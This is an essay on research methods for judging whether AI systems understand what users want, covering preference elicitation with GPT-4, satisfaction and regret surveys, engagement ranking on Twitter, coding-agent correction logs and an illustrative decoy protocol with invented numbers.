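Researchers can test whether a system predicts people's decisions instead of relying on people's descriptions of what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did this with 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. For five minutes, GPT-4 asked some participants which online articles they liked, when it would be ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled example articles instead. Everyone then answered yes or no to new cases, and GPT-4 used their earlier responses to estimate the probability of a yes.

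In all three domains, GPT-4's predictions improved after it asked questions, although for email only one style of question produced a significant improvement. Its questions worked better than a written description in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score took speed into account. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

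One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in ".edu", probably because they had forgotten about universities when writing the rule. Using the written rule as the ground truth would penalize a system that correctly predicted this decision. In the bread cases, it is less clear whether the rule or the decision should be the ground truth, because someone who breaks their own stated principle may have discovered an exception or judged carelessly.

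The main score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. Li and colleagues chose it over simple accuracy because they wanted to take uncertainty into account, but it rewards overconfidence. Suppose a traveller says yes to 75% of hotels of a certain kind. A program that honestly reports 0.75 every time earns an average of

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

whereas a program that always reports 1 earns 0.75. A score based on the logarithm of the probability would favour the honest program. Li and colleagues also report a measure of how well GPT-4 ranked the cases, which doesn't have this flaw. It showed similar trends, but the differences were smaller and less certain.

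Having people judge new cases also doesn't guarantee that the goals are their own. Most people already have some taste in articles, but few have a view on how many subdomains an email address may have, so they may have formed one while answering the questions. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had written a description, and found that a similar share of each group answered yes to each test case. However, shares can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions, as happened when people rated two wordings of the same request in PluriHarms. Writing a description may also shape a person's views, so a better comparison would include people who judged the cases without doing either task first.

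The decisions had no consequences either. Participants said whether they would like to read an article, but they didn't have to spend ten minutes reading it. A person can also make a predictable choice and regret it.

### Satisfaction now and regret later

The simplest way to check a result is to ask the user about it straight away. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares versions of a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a programmer's project) by users' satisfaction ratings. Because ratings are scarce, the method trains a program to predict them from the rest of the interaction. Using these predictions made the confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average. Achieving the same with ratings alone would take about 2.7 times as many.

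Language models judged the same kind of interaction less favorably than users did. The models' judgments may have been too harsh, or users may have been too kind or overlooked mistakes, and satisfaction ratings alone aren't enough to determine which. The tone of users' messages was among the best predictors of their ratings, so a program that predicts satisfaction may partly be learning to detect politeness.

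People can be satisfied with help that doesn't improve their performance. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared people who got useful explanations from an AI agent, people who got explanations with no real content, and people who got none. The group with empty explanations made the largest errors and improved least between practice and testing. The three groups' satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly (p = 0.099), but with a result that close to the usual threshold, a modest difference is still possible.

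Asking about regret soon after a task has similar problems. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people who had used guidance to prepare and analyse data rated their regret about relying on it from 1 to 7. Regret was lower when confidence was higher. That makes sense if confident people had done well, but someone who is confident and wrong has no reason for regret until they learn of the mistake.

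*Tailored to you* (2026) compared two kinds of personalised chatbot with an ordinary one over several sessions. It found no significant difference in how much people regretted their decisions or the information they had shared. The estimated effects were small, at 0.13 and 0.08 standard deviations. People rated the chatbot as more competent with each session, whether or not it was personalised. A company that tested only a personalised version might have taken this rise as evidence that the chatbot was learning about its users.

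A longer delay gives people time to discover the consequences, but many drop out before the follow-up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them completed a second survey about a year later. Suppose 80% of those 439 had said they were glad they used it. The figure for all 1,182 could then be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who dropped out disagreed, to 93%, if they all agreed.

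The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results. The correction narrows the range only if the model captures why people left. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so a survey of current users would also have missed their views.

### When people's behaviour and stated wishes conflict

Companies with millions of users can measure behaviour without asking anyone to fill in a form. They can also randomly assign users to two versions of a product to test whether the difference changes their behaviour, but this doesn't show whether users wanted the change.

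Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in the United States. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

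| | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| User felt angry after reading | +0.27 |
| Author expressed hostility to the user's political opponents or allies | See below |

Tweets attacking the author's political opponents were also more common, by 0.24 standard deviations, but whether users wanted to see them depended on which side was attacked. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets for each user by what that user said they wanted, the new selection contained less hostility overall. Nearly all of the reduction was in attacks on the user's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

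Twitter's randomised tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A researcher who used time spent as the ground truth would conclude that people wanted that ranking. The survey barely supports this conclusion for tweets in general and contradicts it for political tweets. But the re-ranking shows that people's stated wishes can include a bias they might not endorse on reflection.

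The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets on a form may have tired them. They also judged the tweets at a single point in time. Much larger experiments don't necessarily overcome these limitations. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes one that assigned about 2 million Twitter users to a chronological feed. It showed that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but this result concerns what people saw, not what they wanted.

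#### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how users' behaviour could mislead a company that sincerely wants to please them. They imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may make things worse, because the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, they would probably welcome a refill.

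Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, such as a video, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further items. Separately, each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. If a wanted item is worth $v$ on average and each item costs the user $W$ in time they could have spent elsewhere, an average visit has

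$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{W\,p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula comes from items the thoughtful self wanted, and the second comes from items watched on impulse afterward. The table uses invented numbers, with $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Version of the site | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
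| More worthwhile ("salad") | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to stop ("chips") | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

A randomised test of either new version would correctly show that visits became 50% longer, even though one version nearly doubles what users get out of a visit and the other removes most of it. If the company raised $p$ further, to 0.9, the net value would fall to −4, and the thoughtful self, which decides whether to visit at all, would stay away. This reproduces a familiar pattern in which a site's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

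Session length can't distinguish the two new versions, but a small survey could, because users would have wanted about eight of the nine items on the salad version and only five on the chips version. Kleinberg and colleagues define the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's actual ones, so the model doesn't prove that the thoughtful self is right. That definition is one of the choices that Carroll and colleagues said somebody has to make.

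### What corrections to coding agents reveal

Logs from coding agents hold more evidence about intent than clicks do, because they record a request, what the agent did, and often the user's objection. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who installed a logging tool and kept their projects public. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

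This pushback doesn't mean that half of the work failed, since a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for overall success. For many users, correcting a draft may just be a convenient way to explain what they want. The code that users keep is also an incomplete record of their intent. They kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote, but some of the rest may have been exactly what they asked for before they changed their minds. In one session, a user asked the agent to hide a command and later decided to remove it altogether.

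Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used users' corrections to find misunderstandings in 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. GPT-5.4 identified 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done, and classed 27% as misread intent. In 44% of those, the user had left out something important. For example, one user asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with links between them, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly.

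A correction is good evidence that the user doesn't want what the agent just did. It is weaker evidence of what the user wanted beforehand, because someone may realise they prefer separate pages only after seeing endless scrolling. The classification also comes from a judge rather than the user, although the judge sees the user's objection as well as the request. The first pass produced 29,896 episodes, and a second check removed nearly half, including some in which the model had flagged behaviour that the user never objected to.

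Dissatisfied users may also say nothing. Tang and colleagues could not count people who silently rejected the agent's work or fixed the code themselves, and the log contained a resolution for only 9.33% of the episodes. Some people may not know how to object. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of feedback to conversational agents, said they knew what they wanted but could not phrase it so that the model understood.

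Sessions that went badly are especially likely to be missing from SWE-chat, because the logging tool doesn't save a session if the user abandons the agent's work entirely. The average success rating is 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 65.9 if missing failures, each rated zero, made up 10% of all sessions, and 51.2 if they made up 30%. The users are also unusual because they are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from a project run by the company behind the logging tool.

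#### Replaying a user's own session

A log records how a person responded to one agent, but not how they would have responded to another. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds a simulated user from a recorded session and has new agents attempt the same work. Language models list what the user wanted, what they would accept, and what prompted each request. The simulated user then objects to an early code change, for example, only if the new agent makes one.

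Some of these requests arose only because of something that happened during the work, such as a failed test. Among five models, GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks without such requests and fourth on tasks with them. A benchmark that decides in advance everything the user wants would not show this difference.

Simulating users still depends on how the real users' silence is interpreted. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted anything they didn't object to, but acknowledge that some may have stopped before getting what they wanted. In 52% of the replays they examined, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

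The researchers also asked 16 people to judge simulations of themselves. The participants thought that 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did, and 13% did not. Few tests of simulated users ask people to judge inferences about themselves, but it is hard to know whether 49% is high, because a participant might also have recognised themselves in a simulation of somebody else. Many programmers write similar short messages, such as asking an agent to run the tests again.

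### What researchers give up

Studying people as they pursue their own goals can change how they behave. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked some participants to chat with Replika. They waited until the end of the study to ask permission to collect the conversations, because participants who expected someone to read them might have chatted differently. But people with the most personal conversations may be the most likely to refuse.

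Other privacy measures have the same drawback. Participants in He and Yilmaz's study could block websites and delete entries, and Baumann and colleagues removed names, contact details and passwords before releasing their data. These protections are necessary, but because of them, studies of people's own goals under-represent the ones people prefer to keep private, such as those involving health or debt.

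When people pursue their own goals, researchers don't have a complete list of what each person wants, so they can't score a system's inferences exactly. They can still compare two systems by randomly assigning people to them or by having each person judge both, as the 283 people who compared trained assistants did. If politeness raises both systems' ratings equally, it won't change which one ranks higher, but it will make both seem to understand their users better than they do.

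### An illustrative protocol with decoys

A decoy is a plausible but unrelated statement used to measure how readily people agree with anything put to them. An illustrative protocol, with invented numbers, involves 200 travellers who each have a real trip to plan.

1. Before using the assistant, each traveller writes two or three sentences about what they want, what they want to avoid and what they haven't decided. The researchers seal this statement so that the assistant can't see it.
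2. The traveller discusses the trip with the assistant, which then states in two sentences what it thinks the traveller wants.
3. The traveller sees this inference and a decoy on separate screens, in random order, and answers "Is this what you want?" for each. The instructions explain that both, one or neither may be right, so that polite people feel free to say no.
4. The assistant produces a plan. The traveller rates it immediately and again a week later, then rereads the sealed statement and notes anything that has changed.

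The decoy is the inference that the same assistant made for another traveller with a similar opening message, so it matches the inference being tested in style and level of detail. An absurd decoy, such as a skiing holiday for someone going to Lisbon in May, would make any inference look good.

Suppose 85% of travellers accept the inference and 50% accept the decoy.

| | Rejected the decoy | Accepted the decoy | Total |
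|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the inference | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Rejected the inference | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Half of the 170 people who accepted the inference also accepted a description of somebody else's trip. Among those who accepted only one statement, 85 chose the inference and 15 the decoy, so the assistant has clearly learned something about its users. But a single yes is weak evidence. If a statement is equally likely to be the inference or the decoy, a yes raises the probability that it is the inference from 50% to only

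$$\frac{0.85}{0.85+0.50} \approx 63\%$$

If travellers had accepted only 10% of decoys, a yes would raise it to 89%.

The 85% also doesn't reveal how many inferences were right. Let $k$ be the share that were right, and suppose travellers accept every right inference and a share $a$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$0.85 = k + a\,(1-k)$$

If travellers accept wrong inferences as often as decoys, $a$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 70%. But travellers probably accept wrong inferences based on their own conversations more often than those based on a stranger's. If $a$ is 0.8, only 25% of the inferences were right. Wu's participants defended replies they had rejected, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

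Some decoys will be correct by chance, because two travellers can both want a quiet hotel near the centre. When travellers reread their sealed statements, they can mark any decoy that fits. The researchers should report the results with and without those cases.

#### Recording an aim that changed

Suppose a traveller's sealed statement asks for a quiet hotel and the assistant correctly infers this, but a week later the traveller is unhappy with the plan. The researchers should keep the original statement and add a new, dated one that gives the reason for the change. They can then score the inference against what the traveller wanted at the time, and the plan against both the old and new aims.

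| Traveller's reason | How to record it | What follows for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "My sister is coming with her baby, so we need a cot" | New fact from outside | The inference was right, and the low rating doesn't count against it |
| "The assistant told me the quiet area has no late trains" | New fact from the assistant, which the researchers check | If true, the assistant helped; if false, it misled the traveller |
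| "It kept recommending the lively area, so I went along with it" | Influence without a new fact | A high rating for a lively hotel doesn't count as understanding the traveller |
| "I only wrote 'quiet' because it sounded sensible" | Doubtful original statement | The sealed aim can't show whether the inference was right |

People may invent reasons afterwards, so the researchers should check those reasons against the conversation log or ask when the traveller heard about the sister's plans. They should also compare the one-week return rates of people who accepted the inference and people who rejected it, since disappointed users may be less willing to reply.

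Writing the sealed statement could create an aim the traveller wouldn't otherwise have had. Researchers can test for this by having a randomly chosen half of the travellers skip that step. If those travellers ask for different things or accept fewer inferences, writing the statement has changed what the study was meant to measure. Researchers could also have another group plan without an assistant, to measure how often people change their aims within a week on their own.
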